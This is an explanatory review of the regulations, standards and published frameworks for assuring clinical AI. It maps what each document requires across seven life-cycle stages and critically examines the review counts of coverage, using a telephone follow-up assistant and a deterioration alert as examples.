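# Standards and Guidance for Assuring Clinical AI: What Each Document Requires and Which Life-Cycle Stages It Covers

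## Clinical AI, assurance and the stages of a product's life

A clinical AI system is software that uses machine learning to inform, support or carry out patient care. Machine learning means that an algorithm derived the software's behaviour from data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Assurance means using evidence that others can examine to justify people's confidence that such a system is safe and does what its maker claims. Regulators, standards bodies, health services and professional societies have published documents on how to do this, and Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues (2023), in *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare*, put their number in the hundreds.

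The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* uses "assurance" broadly, to mean any way to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy a system is, whether the developer, the organisation deploying it or an outside firm does the work. Engineers usually use the word more narrowly. *Systems and software engineering* (2019), a vocabulary standard that ISO/IEC/IEEE reissued in 2025, centres on a stated claim supported by an argument and evidence. The narrow use is more helpful for comparing documents, because a test result is only useful as evidence once someone states the claim it is meant to support. For example, an accuracy figure from one hospital's archive may be good evidence that a model reads that hospital's scans well, but almost no evidence that patients elsewhere will do better.

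### Three examples

An image reader examines a scan and predicts whether and where it shows signs of disease, usually for a radiologist who then decides.

A deterioration alert runs in the background on a hospital ward. It takes vital signs and blood results from the electronic record, estimates the chance that a patient will soon become seriously ill, and notifies a nurse or doctor when the estimate crosses a threshold. Its benefit depends heavily on how staff respond, and staff who receive too many alerts start to ignore them.

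The telephone assistant is Dora, a real product made by the company Ufonia, which *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) describes. Hospital staff book patients into a Dora clinic much as they would an ordinary appointment. The system rings the patient's landline or mobile, turns the patient's speech into text, classifies it, selects a reply and speaks it. The developer checks the calls and returns the outcomes to the hospital, where a clinician reviews all the outcomes for some kinds of conversation. Twelve NHS trusts were using Dora in 2023, most widely for follow-up after cataract surgery. In a review of 1,015 consecutive calls, 742 patients answered and completed the call, and 445 of those no longer needed an appointment with a clinician.

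### Three measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Machine-learning engineers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision", so the same quantity can appear under both names in one product's documents.

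An early study of Dora after cataract surgery, which Kaas and colleagues report, found a sensitivity of 94% (95% confidence interval 85 to 98) and a specificity of 86% (80 to 92). The yardstick was the judgement of an ophthalmologist who did not know what Dora had recommended. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 patients called really need to see a clinician. Dora would flag 94 of them and miss 6. Among the other 900 it would wrongly flag 14%, which is 126 people. That makes 220 flags, of which 94 are right, for a positive predictive value of about 43%. If only 20 in 1,000 need a clinician, the same software produces about 19 correct flags and 137 false ones, and the value falls to 12%. In general:

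positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. A hospital that reads only the first two figures in a brochure therefore cannot tell how many false alarms its own staff will face.

### When software becomes a medical device

Most of the binding rules apply only to medical devices, meaning products that the law treats as serving a medical purpose. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates these devices. Its *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026) restates the legal test, under which software is a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Software does not become a device just because it is used in a hospital or contains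 a language model.

Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which is the maker's statement of what the product is for, who uses it and on whom. Regulators determine this from the label, the instructions and the advertising. The MHRA gives two examples of ambient scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft a summary for the clinician to correct. The first is not a medical device. The second does exactly the same thing, but it is a device solely because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A maker also cannot avoid the rules by printing "not for diagnosis" on a product and then implying otherwise in a sales presentation.

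US law draws a similar boundary in a different way. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), interprets that exclusion. Software must meet four criteria to qualify. The first rules out anything intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, so an image reader can never qualify, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The fourth requires that the clinician be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently and not rely primarily on the software, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A deterioration alert that displays only a risk score would seem to have trouble meeting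 the fourth criterion.

A good statement of intended purpose is fairly long. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) suggests covering the medical purpose, the disease, the patients, the users, the setting, the contraindications, and the software's inputs and outputs, including where they fit in the clinical workflow. The document comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators try to align their approaches. IMDRF treats otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their contexts of use differ. For example, an image reader that sorts a radiologist's queue could need different evidence from one that replaces the second radiologist, even if both run the same code.

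The MHRA warns in *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) that a poorly defined purpose impedes the clinical evidence, the quality system and the surveillance after sale. For example, nobody can choose the right test patients for a product if its maker hasn't specified which patients it is for. The NHS advises that a later change to the intended purpose needs review by the approved body, the outside organisation that certifies devices in the UK, if the product's class involves one.

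A product's risk class determines how much of this outside checking it gets. In Great Britain, MHRA uses classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and an outside body must certify any product in class IIa or above. Software that provides decisive information for a diagnosis belongs in class IIa. Software intended to monitor vital functions whose changes could put a patient in immediate danger belongs in class IIb, which may include some deterioration alerts. Dora was in class I in 2023, as clinical management support. That classification could be contested, because MHRA also counts a product as diagnostic if its maker claims that it supports a clinician in diagnostic tasks, and a call that sorts out who needs to see an ophthalmologist is close to doing that. Other countries define their classes differently.

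### The seven stages

A product's life divides usefully into seven stages:

1. **Problem definition.** A team settles the clinical problem, the patients, the users and the intended purpose.
2. **Data and model development.** Developers collect and label data, then train and tune the model.
3. **Validation on stored data.** Testers run the finished model on past records it has never met, ideally from places or periods that played no part in building it (external validation).
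4. **Clinical evaluation.** Researchers study the whole product with its intended users, sometimes first in "silent" mode, where it runs on current patients but the treating clinicians do not see its output.
5. **Market clearance.** The maker obtains whatever legal permission the product's risk class demands.
6. **Local deployment.** A hospital connects the product to its systems, trains staff and tests it on its own patients (local validation).
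7. **Monitoring, change and retirement.** The maker and the hospital watch for failures and for drift, meaning changes in patients, equipment or practice that alter performance, and they update the product or switch it off.

Products do not go through these stages in a fixed order. Software that is not a device skips market clearance, and a product that has problems in use returns to an earlier stage. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (7 April 2026) includes a route from evaluation in use back to planning and then directly to re-testing, without retraining, because the right remedy may be to change the labelling rather than the model.

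"Validation" has two meanings in clinical AI. Many machine-learning engineers use it for a step in tuning, where they try out versions of a model on data held back from training. Device regulators use it to mean confirming, with objective evidence, that a product consistently meets the requirements of a specific intended use. IMDRF recommends that device makers avoid the tuning sense, but some still use it, so a statement that a model was "validated" may need clarifying.

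### Other ways to cut the life cycle

Bodies that publish guidance divide a product's life into different stages. The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) compares four versions in a table. The US General Services Administration has three stages: design, develop and deploy. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and an earlier Academy report each have seven, and the new code has five. None of the four has a stage for market clearance.

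The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems, technology firms and patient advocates, uses six stages in CHAI's *Responsible AI Guide* (2025), and IMDRF's draft has eight. Set against the seven stages above, three of these life cycles look like this:

| Stage | National Academy of Medicine (5) | CHAI (6) | IMDRF draft (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Problem definition | Problem scoping, design and planning | Define problem and plan | Planning and design |
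| 2 Data and model development | Data management; model development | Design; engineer | Data collection; model building and tuning |
| 3 Validation on stored data | Part of model development | Part of "engineer" and "assess" | Part of verification and validation |
| 4 Clinical evaluation | No separate stage | Silent test in "assess"; pilot | Part of verification and validation |
| 5 Market clearance | None | A compliance step in "assess" | The boundary before deployment |
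| 6 Local deployment | Implement and scale | "Assess", pilot, deploy | Deployment |
| 7 Monitoring, change, retirement | Monitoring and decommissioning | Deploy and monitor | Operations; real-world evaluation; sunsetting |

The differences matter most around stages 3 to 5. IMDRF distinguishes external validation, which concerns the model, from clinical evaluation, which concerns the whole device with its users and workflow. But it puts both in verification and validation, the fourth of its eight steps. Depending on risk, the acceptable designs for clinical evaluation range from retrospective studies through silent running and simulation to prospective studies in the place of use. A maker could therefore finish this step and reach deployment before anyone has used the product in the care of a patient. That may be reasonable for a low-risk product, but it is a good reason to keep stages 3 and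 4 apart when comparing what documents require.

How a document divides the life cycle also depends on its intended reader. IMDRF writes for manufacturers, so its draft has no step for a hospital's purchase. The National Academy of Medicine includes procurement in model development, reasoning that a hospital either builds a system or buys one and adapts it. CHAI puts the decision to build, buy or partner at the end of its first stage. It plans for later editions to have a finished product enter the life cycle at "assess" when it comes to a new hospital. That hospital would start halfway through CHAI's life cycle, and would have to trust that the earlier stages were done properly or ask the vendor for records.

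A document described as covering the whole life cycle can therefore end at deployment, leave market clearance out of its scope, or extend to deleting the data from a retired product.

### How much force a document has

The documents also differ in what happens to someone who ignores them. In rough order, strongest first:

1. **Law.** The UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 bind anyone who sells a device in Great Britain.
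2. **Standards that a regulator recognises.** ISO 13485, on quality management for device makers, is voluntary as a text, but IMDRF gives it as an example of the standards that regulators write into their requirements.
3. **Regulator guidance.** FDA's document on decision-support software is one example. Guidance explains how a regulator reads the law, and MHRA states that its own guidance generally creates no legally enforceable duties.
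4. **Health-service requirements.** NHS England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both apply to most deployments of Dora.
5. **Professional guidance.** The Society of Radiographers' working group on AI published advice for imaging and radiotherapy staff in 2021.
6. **Reporting guidelines.** CONSORT-AI is a checklist of what a published report of a randomised trial of an AI system must disclose. It sets no pass mark for the result.
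7. **Voluntary frameworks.** CHAI's guide is one; a developer may follow it or not.

The order is not strict. If an NHS customer insists on DCB0129, the supplier will find that standard harder to avoid than regulator guidance, and buyers can make almost any document a condition of sale. BS 30440 is a British standard for healthcare AI with 18 criteria that an external auditor can check. It is voluntary and does not replace legislation, but Sujan and colleagues point out that healthcare providers can require it of their suppliers. IMDRF's documents have legal effect only where a national regulator adopts them, and the table in IMDRF (2026) shows which members have implemented, partly implemented or not implemented each document.

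Regulators can also withdraw guidance without a change in the law. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on 7 January 2026, one day after issuing the revised guidance on decision support. IMDRF's 2026 draft still lists the forum's own 2017 document on clinical evaluation among its references. A citation is therefore weak evidence that a particular regulator still relies on the cited document.

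### Kinds of evidence

The documents are best grouped by the kind of evidence they call for, because sorting them by issuer or date would separate documents with similar requirements. There are eight kinds of evidence: engineering records of how a team built the product; safety arguments and the hazard analysis behind them; tests on stored patient data; live studies and randomised trials; manufacturers' submissions to regulators; competency tests, which examine a system somewhat as a medical school examines a student; a hospital's own checks before use; and observation of the product in use.

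## What reviews of the documents have counted

Several research teams have collected guidance documents on clinical AI, recorded what each one covers and published the totals. These totals show where guidance writers have focused their effort. They can also be used to test a 2023 claim that there is less guidance for the stages after a product is cleared for sale.

### The 2023 map

Kaas and colleagues made that claim using a map of standards and guidance, drawn as background to their case study of Dora. The map runs from early research and model development, through evaluation and regulatory clearance, to deployment, widespread use and continuing evaluation. Existing frameworks sit towards the early end. Kaas and colleagues wrote that few practical frameworks show developers and users "what good looks like" in monitoring, maintaining and updating a model after clearance. They were concerned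 about this gap because a system has its largest effect on patients after deployment.

The map was an illustration and was not based on a systematic search. Three of the paper's six authors worked for Dora's maker, Ufonia, and the paper tries out a new assurance framework. The claim may still be right, but it needs better evidence. In *Frameworks for procurement, integration, monitoring, and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools*, Khan, Hoodbhoy and colleagues (2024) similarly concluded from a systematic review that existing frameworks largely concentrate on the initial stage of implementation. Later reviews give figures for each stage, which range from 9% to 84% for monitoring.

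### Coverage by stage

The lowest figure comes from Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*. They searched Medline, several earlier reviews and a library of reporting guidelines for guidance on developing or evaluating decision support built from patient data. The search ran up to September 2024, and they kept 32 frameworks from 165 records. Fifteen describe how to do this work, 12 cover how to report it, and 5 help readers appraise published studies. The review lists which of 11 phases each framework covers.

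*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, 2026) has the highest count, with 19 frameworks selected from 10,175 records. It included only documents whose authors explicitly labelled them as AI governance for health systems. Eight of the 19 address a single organisation, three a local area, five a country and three an international audience.

In *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) looked for frameworks published from 2019 to 2024 for putting AI into use in healthcare, and sorted the recommendations of 29 articles into seven domains.

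Set against the seven stages of a product's life, the three counts look like this:

| Stage | Development and evaluation guidance (32) | Implementation frameworks (29) | Health-system governance frameworks (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Problem definition | 6 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 Data and model development | 18 | 16 | 17 (data governance) |
| 3 Validation on stored data | 20 | 16 (all testing together) | 18 (all testing together) |
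| 4 Clinical evaluation | 13 | Included in stage 3 | Included in stage 3 |
| 5 Market clearance | 4 | Not counted | Not counted |
| 6 Local deployment | 12 | 16 | 9 (fit with clinical workflow) |
| 7 Monitoring, change, retirement | 3 | 17 | 16 |

The first column merges the 11 phases that Evans and colleagues used. It puts data preparation, model development and software development in stage 2, and simulation, small clinical studies and large trials in stage 4. The middle column is the least reliable because Hussein and colleagues report inconsistent figures. They give 35 frameworks in their abstract but 29 articles in their results, and in their table of those articles the row totals sum to 108 and the column totals to 104. They also write that organisational structure received less attention than other domains, although its total of 17 is the joint highest.

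In the first column, validation on stored data is covered most often, and monitoring and approval least often. The four documents that cover approval all came from government bodies. The three frameworks that cover monitoring are a 2009 statement on reporting evaluations in health informatics, a 2019 "roadmap" for responsible machine learning by Wiens and colleagues, and a 2020 list of 20 critical questions by Vollmer and colleagues. Twelve of the 32 frameworks appeared after 2020, and none of them covers monitoring.

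Evans and colleagues mainly examined the role these documents give to clinicians. Nine of the 32 documents make no recommendation about clinicians. The others mostly treat them as future users, and no reporting guideline treats them as experts whose knowledge should shape the product. None of the frameworks recommends involving clinicians in data preparation or surveillance. That seems a real omission, since hospitals record diagnoses and treatments differently and the staff who record them are well placed to explain the differences.

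### Why the counts for monitoring disagree

Publication dates are only part of the explanation. Ten of the 16 governance frameworks that cover monitoring date from 2023 or later, so Kaas and colleagues could not have included most of them in their map. But Evans and colleagues searched until September 2024 and still found almost nothing on monitoring.

Most of the difference between the reviews comes from the kind of document each team collected. Reporting guidelines apply to published studies, and most such studies end before the product goes into routine use. In Evans and colleagues' sample, 11 of the 12 reporting documents and all five appraisal documents omit monitoring. Only two of the 15 methods documents include it, which is less surprising given that the team selected for guidance on development and evaluation. Governance frameworks are usually written for a hospital or health system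 that will use the product for years, and seven of the eight frameworks for single organisations in Alami include monitoring.

An earlier project shows the same effect within one study. In *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI*, van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues (2023) developed SALIENT, a step-by-step scheme for hospitals. They drafted it by turning items from reporting guidelines for prediction models, early live studies and randomised trials into tasks. For example, an item on how researchers handled missing data became a task in building the data pipeline. They then screened 2,652 abstracts, found 20 implementation frameworks and extracted 247 stages, themes and smaller elements from them. Of these, 92 (37%) matched the draft scheme fully, 98 (40%) partly and 57 (23%) not at all.

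To fill the gaps, the team added 16 tasks and five broader themes, including governance. One of the new tasks was to track shifts in the data and the quality of the AI. The reporting guidelines already called for a description of the patients in each study, including any shift from earlier data, but not for ongoing monitoring of a live system. The team's scheme therefore had no such task until they added a second kind of document to their sources.

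Reviewers also differ in how much a document must say about a topic before they count it as covered. Alami credits a New Zealand framework by Whittaker and colleagues with covering all six governance processes in the review, while Hussein and colleagues credit what appears to be the same paper with covering only three of their seven domains.

The reviews disagree about oversight committees too, probably for the same reasons. According to Alami, all 19 governance frameworks stress the role of multidisciplinary bodies. The scoping review *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations* covered a wider set of 77 frameworks for acute care, from searches updated in March 2025, and found an oversight mechanism such as an AI committee in only 15 (19.5%). Ten frameworks (13.0%) had all four components the review looked for: guiding principles, methods of assessment, stages of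 the life cycle and oversight.

If the 2023 claim means that few documents mention monitoring, it is about right for guidance addressed to researchers and wrong for recent guidance addressed to health systems. But Kaas and colleagues wrote about *practical* frameworks, and on that reading the claim holds up fairly well. Of the eight organisational frameworks in Alami, four call for regular checks on performance and impact, while only two extend monitoring to equity, cost and staff satisfaction. Three raise the continuing expense of monitoring as a problem. A framework can count as covering monitoring if it only recommends audits in general terms, which leaves a hospital to work out what to measure, how often, and when to switch the product off.

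Problem definition has the same weakness. Fourteen of the 19 governance frameworks advise identifying the need a product should meet, but none supplies a tool or guideline for doing so.

### Scores for quality

Alami also contains an attempt to grade the documents, using an adapted version of AGREE-HS, an instrument for appraising guidance on health systems. Two raters scored each framework from 1 to 7 on five items: the topic, the participants, the methods of development, the recommendations and "implementability", which covers matters such as feasibility, barriers and resources. The five scores add up to between 5 and 35, and the overall score is:

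overall score = (points obtained − 5) ÷ (35 − 5) × 100%

Fourteen of the 19 frameworks scored 3 or lower on methods, and 17 scored 3 or lower on implementability. The review classes seven frameworks as high quality, but its cut-offs divide the sample into thirds, so "high" means the best third of this group. A local framework by Arnaout and colleagues scored 7 for participants, 7 for topic, 2 for methods, 4 for recommendations and 1, the lowest possible mark, for implementability. Its total of 21 points (53%) was just enough for the top class.

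The instrument's scores also depend on what a document reports. A framework gets a 1 on any item for which it gives no relevant information, so a careful team that published only its conclusions would score badly on methods. Government bodies often publish this way. Evans and colleagues found that none of the four government publications in their sample explained how it was developed. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the advice is bad, though it is a good reason to ask where the advice came from.

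### How to read the 11.4% figure

In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies*, López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues (2026) searched six databases and a library of reporting guidelines up to February 2026. They found 3,363 records, read 391 documents in full and kept 46 frameworks. Two of these dealt only with ethics, so most of the figures on validation are out of 44. Of the 44, 39 (which they give as 88%) were meant for research and four for judging usefulness in clinical practice. Only five (11.4%) were rated "complete" for validation.

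To be rated "complete", a framework had to require testing on independent external data and also consider the design of the study that produced the data. The detailed table lists five frameworks as "complete", five as "incomplete", three as "wrong" and the other 31 as "not reported". The five complete frameworks make up 38% of the 13 that received a rating. The table does not show that nearly nine in ten frameworks accept weak validation, because many of the 31 had little reason to set rules for external test data. CONSORT-AI, for instance, is about reporting randomised trials, and CHEERS-AI is about reporting economic evaluations.

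The 11.4% is rough for other reasons too. The text lists six frameworks as examples of the five complete ones, and the table rates one of the six, a guide to reporting models built on clustered data, as "wrong". CLAIM, a checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging, appears twice, with its 2020 edition rated "complete" and its 2024 update "incomplete". The 46 also include documents that are hard to call evaluation frameworks, such as a simulation study of sample sizes, a manual on writing prompts for public health work, and a review of dental schools' guidelines on generative AI. The team itself says the last of these "does not create or validate an evaluation framework".

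The team also drew a "gap map", in which no framework met the standard for validation. This standard was stricter than the one used for the 11.4% figure, because a framework had to address clinical usefulness and suitable performance measures as well as be rated "complete". MINIMAR, a proposal for minimum reporting on medical AI, came closest. It was clinically oriented and rated "complete", but the table lists no performance measures for it.

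The ethics scores use yet another denominator. The team compared the frameworks with ten principles from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Human oversight of AI scored lowest, at 24.4%, and awareness and education scored highest, at 71.1%. These percentages appear to be shares of the available points, not shares of frameworks. Each framework could earn two points on a principle for addressing it directly or one for addressing it indirectly, so 45 frameworks could earn up to 90 points, and all five percentages given in the text correspond to whole numbers of points out of 90. On that reading, human oversight received 22 points, which could mean that 11 frameworks addressed it directly, 22 addressed it indirectly, or some mixture of the two.

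López Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the gap map required judgement and should not be used as a definitive ranking. Their broadest finding, that most of these frameworks are for researchers, looks sound, though this is partly because they searched a library of reporting guidelines, which are generally written for researchers.

### From documents to practice

*AI Quality Standards in Health Care* (Kuziemsky, Chrimes and colleagues, 2024) examined 33 reviews of health AI research published between 2020 and 2022 for signs that quality standards were being used. Thirteen of the reviews (39%) had applied some quality standard to the studies they covered. The paper also examined every tenth original study from those reviews, 178 in all, and found that 25 (14%) mentioned using or needing a standard.

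Actual use was probably lower than 14%, because the team counted mentions and defined standards broadly. Their list includes the Declaration of Helsinki on research ethics and RxNorm, a vocabulary of drug names, neither of which tests whether an AI system works. The studies also could not have used guidelines that came out after them, such as DECIDE-AI, the 2022 guideline for early live studies, and the current guideline for prediction models, published in 2024. The finding is best read as a baseline from the early years of this literature, and is weak evidence of what researchers do in 2026.

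Evidence that the frameworks help anyone is scarcer still. *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations* found that nobody had evaluated whether any of its 77 frameworks makes AI safer or more responsible. López Medina and colleagues found that only two of their 46 had been tested empirically, and those tests checked whether the instruments measured consistently and captured what they were meant to. Some frameworks are in use, including one at Duke University Health System in the United States that covered 52 models when it was described, according to Hussein and colleagues. But this does not show that patients there fare better, or that a smaller hospital could afford the same arrangements. Hussein and colleagues found that existing frameworks tend to suit large academic systems with specialist staff.

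Counting the documents that address each life-cycle stage can show which stages have received little attention, which is useful to anyone deciding what to write next. The counts don't measure whether the advice is right, and a stage with 20 documents may have no better guidance than a stage with one good document.

The samples also omit most of the documents that carry legal or commercial force. The reviews draw mainly on databases of journal articles, which rarely include regulations and engineering standards. The frameworks listed by Evans, López Medina, Hussein and their colleagues, and in Alami, do not include the NHS standard DCB0129, the British standard BS 30440 or the quality-management standard ISO 13485. An NHS supplier may have to satisfy all three, whereas a checklist that appears in two or three of the reviews may not be mandatory for anyone.

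The samples are also geographically narrow. Ten of the 19 governance frameworks in Alami's review have first authors in the United States or Canada, and none has a first author in a low-income country. Khan and colleagues had earlier noted that low-income countries contributed little to the frameworks they reviewed.

At least one of the counted documents is no longer in force. The review by Evans and colleagues includes the clinical evaluation guidance that FDA withdrew in January 2026, about six weeks before the review appeared.

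## Engineering records and audits

The standards that the reviews mostly left out require a maker to show how it built its product. The evidence is a set of plans, specifications, test reports and change logs, which an auditor can read without running the software. ISO and IEC, the international bodies behind most of these standards, wrote the core ones with conventional software in mind. Turpin and White report in *Identifying applicable rules and regulations* that in 2021 BSI, the UK's national standards body, found 236 standards relevant to machine learning in healthcare, but none specific to medical AI.

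### Four standards and their records

ISO 13485 sets requirements for a medical device company's quality management system, meaning its written procedures for design, purchasing, production, checking and correction. The resulting records include design inputs (what the product has to do), tests that trace back to those inputs, checks on suppliers, assessments of changes, and corrective actions after a fault. The standard applies to makers of scalpels as well as software. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 31,215 certificates covering 43,957 sites. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that FDA's quality rule has incorporated the 2016 edition since 2 February 2026.

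IEC 62304 covers how a manufacturer develops and maintains medical device software. The manufacturer first writes a development plan, then the requirements, an architecture and a detailed design. It tests the smallest parts (units), the assembled parts and the whole system. At release, it lists the known defects and justifies shipping with them. It also keeps a record of every version, a log of problems and their resolution, and an analysis of how the software could contribute to harm.

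The amount of this work depends on a safety class. The maker asks what harm a software failure could lead to, after allowing for protections outside the software:

- **Class A:** no unacceptable risk.
- **Class B:** an injury that is not serious.
- **Class C:** death or serious injury.

Software in every class needs version control and problem resolution, but only class C software needs a documented detailed design, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a software vendor's guide. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation, explains that the maker must assume a software failure probability of 1 when choosing the class. The maker of a deterioration alert therefore cannot argue for class A because its code rarely crashes, but it could argue that nurses' routine observations would detect the deterioration anyway. These classes are separate from the legal risk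 classes.

IEC 62304 leaves out the beginning and end of a product's development. It was written for software inside hardware, so it leaves user needs and final validation to standards for the whole device, according to the *AI software life cycle specification* (2023) from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. IEC 82304-1, published in 2016, covers these stages for software sold on its own, including health software that is not a medical device. It adds a statement of intended use, an initial risk assessment, and requirements written from the user's point of view. For later stages, it adds a validation plan and report, monitoring after launch, and a retirement plan that sets out how to notify users and what to do with stored patient data.

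ISO/IEC 5338 describes the life cycle of AI systems in any industry. It adds processes for acquiring knowledge, engineering data and continuously validating models, so a maker that follows it should have a record of where its data came from and how they were prepared. In *A Review of AI Life Cycle-related Standards*, Cepeda-Zapata, Loughran and colleagues scored published AI standards on how well they could serve as the basis for a medical device life cycle, and ISO/IEC 5338 scored highest, with 4 out of 5. Both ISO/IEC 5338 and IEC 62304 derive from the general software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207. The researchers think this will make the two easier to combine, but they had not yet tried to do so.

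### What the older standards miss

In conventional software, a requirement such as "warn if systolic pressure falls below 90" becomes a few lines of code that a colleague can review and a unit test can check. An AI image reader's code may also be short and correct, but the reader's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. A detailed design can describe the network's layers but can't explain why the network flags one scan and not another. Most of the evidence about behaviour must therefore come from the data, and IEC 62304 has no process for collecting, labelling or dividing data.

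Suppose an archive holds five scans of every patient, and an engineer assigns 20% of the scans to the test set at random. For any test scan, the chance that the patient's other four scans are also in the test set is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. So about 99.8% of the test scans come from patients with at least one scan in the training data. The model can then score well partly by recognising individual patients, and will do worse on new ones. The requirements, unit tests, version records and release notes could all be complete and accurate without revealing this mistake.

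ITU recommends a data plan alongside the software plan, covering acquisition, preparation, training, evaluation and operation, with steps to protect the integrity of training and test data. The recommendation is not mandatory, as the document contains no mandatory provisions. It may meet some resistance from data scientists, since Cepeda-Zapata and colleagues cite a tendency among them not to follow an explicit development process.

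A data plan still needs a criterion for adequate data. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds that general data quality standards have no harmonised definition of "good data" for clinical safety, and that newer AI standards have not provided one for medical systems.

### The revision of IEC 62304

The edition in force is still the 2006 text with a 2015 amendment. An earlier attempt at a second edition was withdrawn around the turn of 2022. The current attempt produced a committee draft in 2025, which drew just under 1,500 comments, and a second committee draft was expected in August 2026. In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029, while the responsible committee's business plan gives 2028 (IEC, 2026).

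The draft second edition of IEC 62304 would extend the standard from medical device software to all health software and replace the three safety classes with two levels. Level I roughly matches class A, and level II combines classes B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). The change in classification may be smaller than it looks, because German committee members have discussed letting manufacturers reintroduce something like classes B and C in their own development plans.

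The revision is unlikely to close the gap on data. The 2025 draft described planning for an AI development life cycle, but the July 2026 working draft puts the AI material in an informative annex and adds no mandatory requirements, according to IntuitionLabs, which cites the German standards organisation VDE. Separate standards are more likely to provide binding detail. Cepeda-Zapata and colleagues list projects on data management, performance evaluation and testing for AI devices. The testing standard, IEC 63450, has reached a draft for vote, and German public comment ran from 24 July to 24 September 2026, according to DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

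### Good Machine Learning Practice

In October 2021, FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA jointly issued ten general principles for AI developers, which appear in MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) then adopted a revised version, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* page now refers readers to the IMDRF version.

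| | Principle in the 2025 text | Main change from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand the intended purpose and use expertise from several disciplines | Intended purpose moves into the heading |
| 2 | Follow good software engineering, device design and security practice | Adds quality management, usability, traceability and reproducibility |
| 3 | Use datasets that represent the intended patients in clinical evaluation | Adds location, medical condition and monitoring data; drops the mention of study participants |
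| 4 | Keep training data independent of test data | Adds external validation in proportion to risk |
| 5 | Choose reference standards that are fit for purpose | Replaces "best available methods"; the maker documents its reasons |
| 6 | Suit the model to the data and the intended purpose | Adds the choice of model and the effect on subgroups |
| 7 | Assess people and AI together in the intended setting | No longer limited to products with a "human in the loop"; adds overreliance and foreseeable misuse |
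| 8 | Test under clinically relevant conditions | Very little |
| 9 | Give users clear, essential information | Adds benefits and risks, study methods and the timing of updates |
| 10 | Monitor deployed models and manage the risks of retraining | Monitoring becomes ongoing, at a level that suits the risk |

A reference standard, in principle 5, is the accepted right answer for each test case, such as a diagnosis that several radiologists agree on.

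*IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) called the two versions "practically identical". That is fair for most of the headings, but some changes to the text under them could alter what a maker has to do. Under the 2021 wording of principle 4, a maker could test only on held-back patients from the hospital that supplied its training data. The 2025 wording also calls for external validation, though it leaves the amount to judgement. The new principle 7 covers interactions with patients and caregivers, which matters for a product like Dora that talks to patients with no clinician on the line.

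Under the 2021 text of principle 3, both clinical study participants and datasets should represent the intended patients. The 2025 text mentions only datasets for training, testing and monitoring, so a maker could read it as less demanding about who takes part in a clinical study.

The 2025 introduction also covers generative AI. It warns that a device may contain a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) that another company trained and whose origins the device maker does not control.

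These principles set no thresholds and specify no records, so nobody can fail an audit against them. IMDRF describes them as a "call to action" to standards bodies and regulators. Its April 2026 draft on the AI life cycle makes them somewhat more usable, with an appendix that traces each principle to steps in development and use.

### Two standards written for audit

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, does for an organisation's use of AI what ISO 13485 does for device manufacturing. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* summarises three of its clauses. Clause 8.1 requires the organisation to plan and control its AI operations. Clause 9.1 requires it to determine what to monitor and measure, and how and when to evaluate performance. Clause 10 requires correction and improvement when performance deviates. Since each organisation chooses its own measures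 under clause 9.1, two certified organisations could monitor quite different things.

Independent certification bodies carry out the audits. *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025), a companion standard from July 2025, sets requirements for their competence and consistency. ITWeb reports that BSI was the first to be accredited for this work by both the UK and Dutch accreditation bodies (*BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*).

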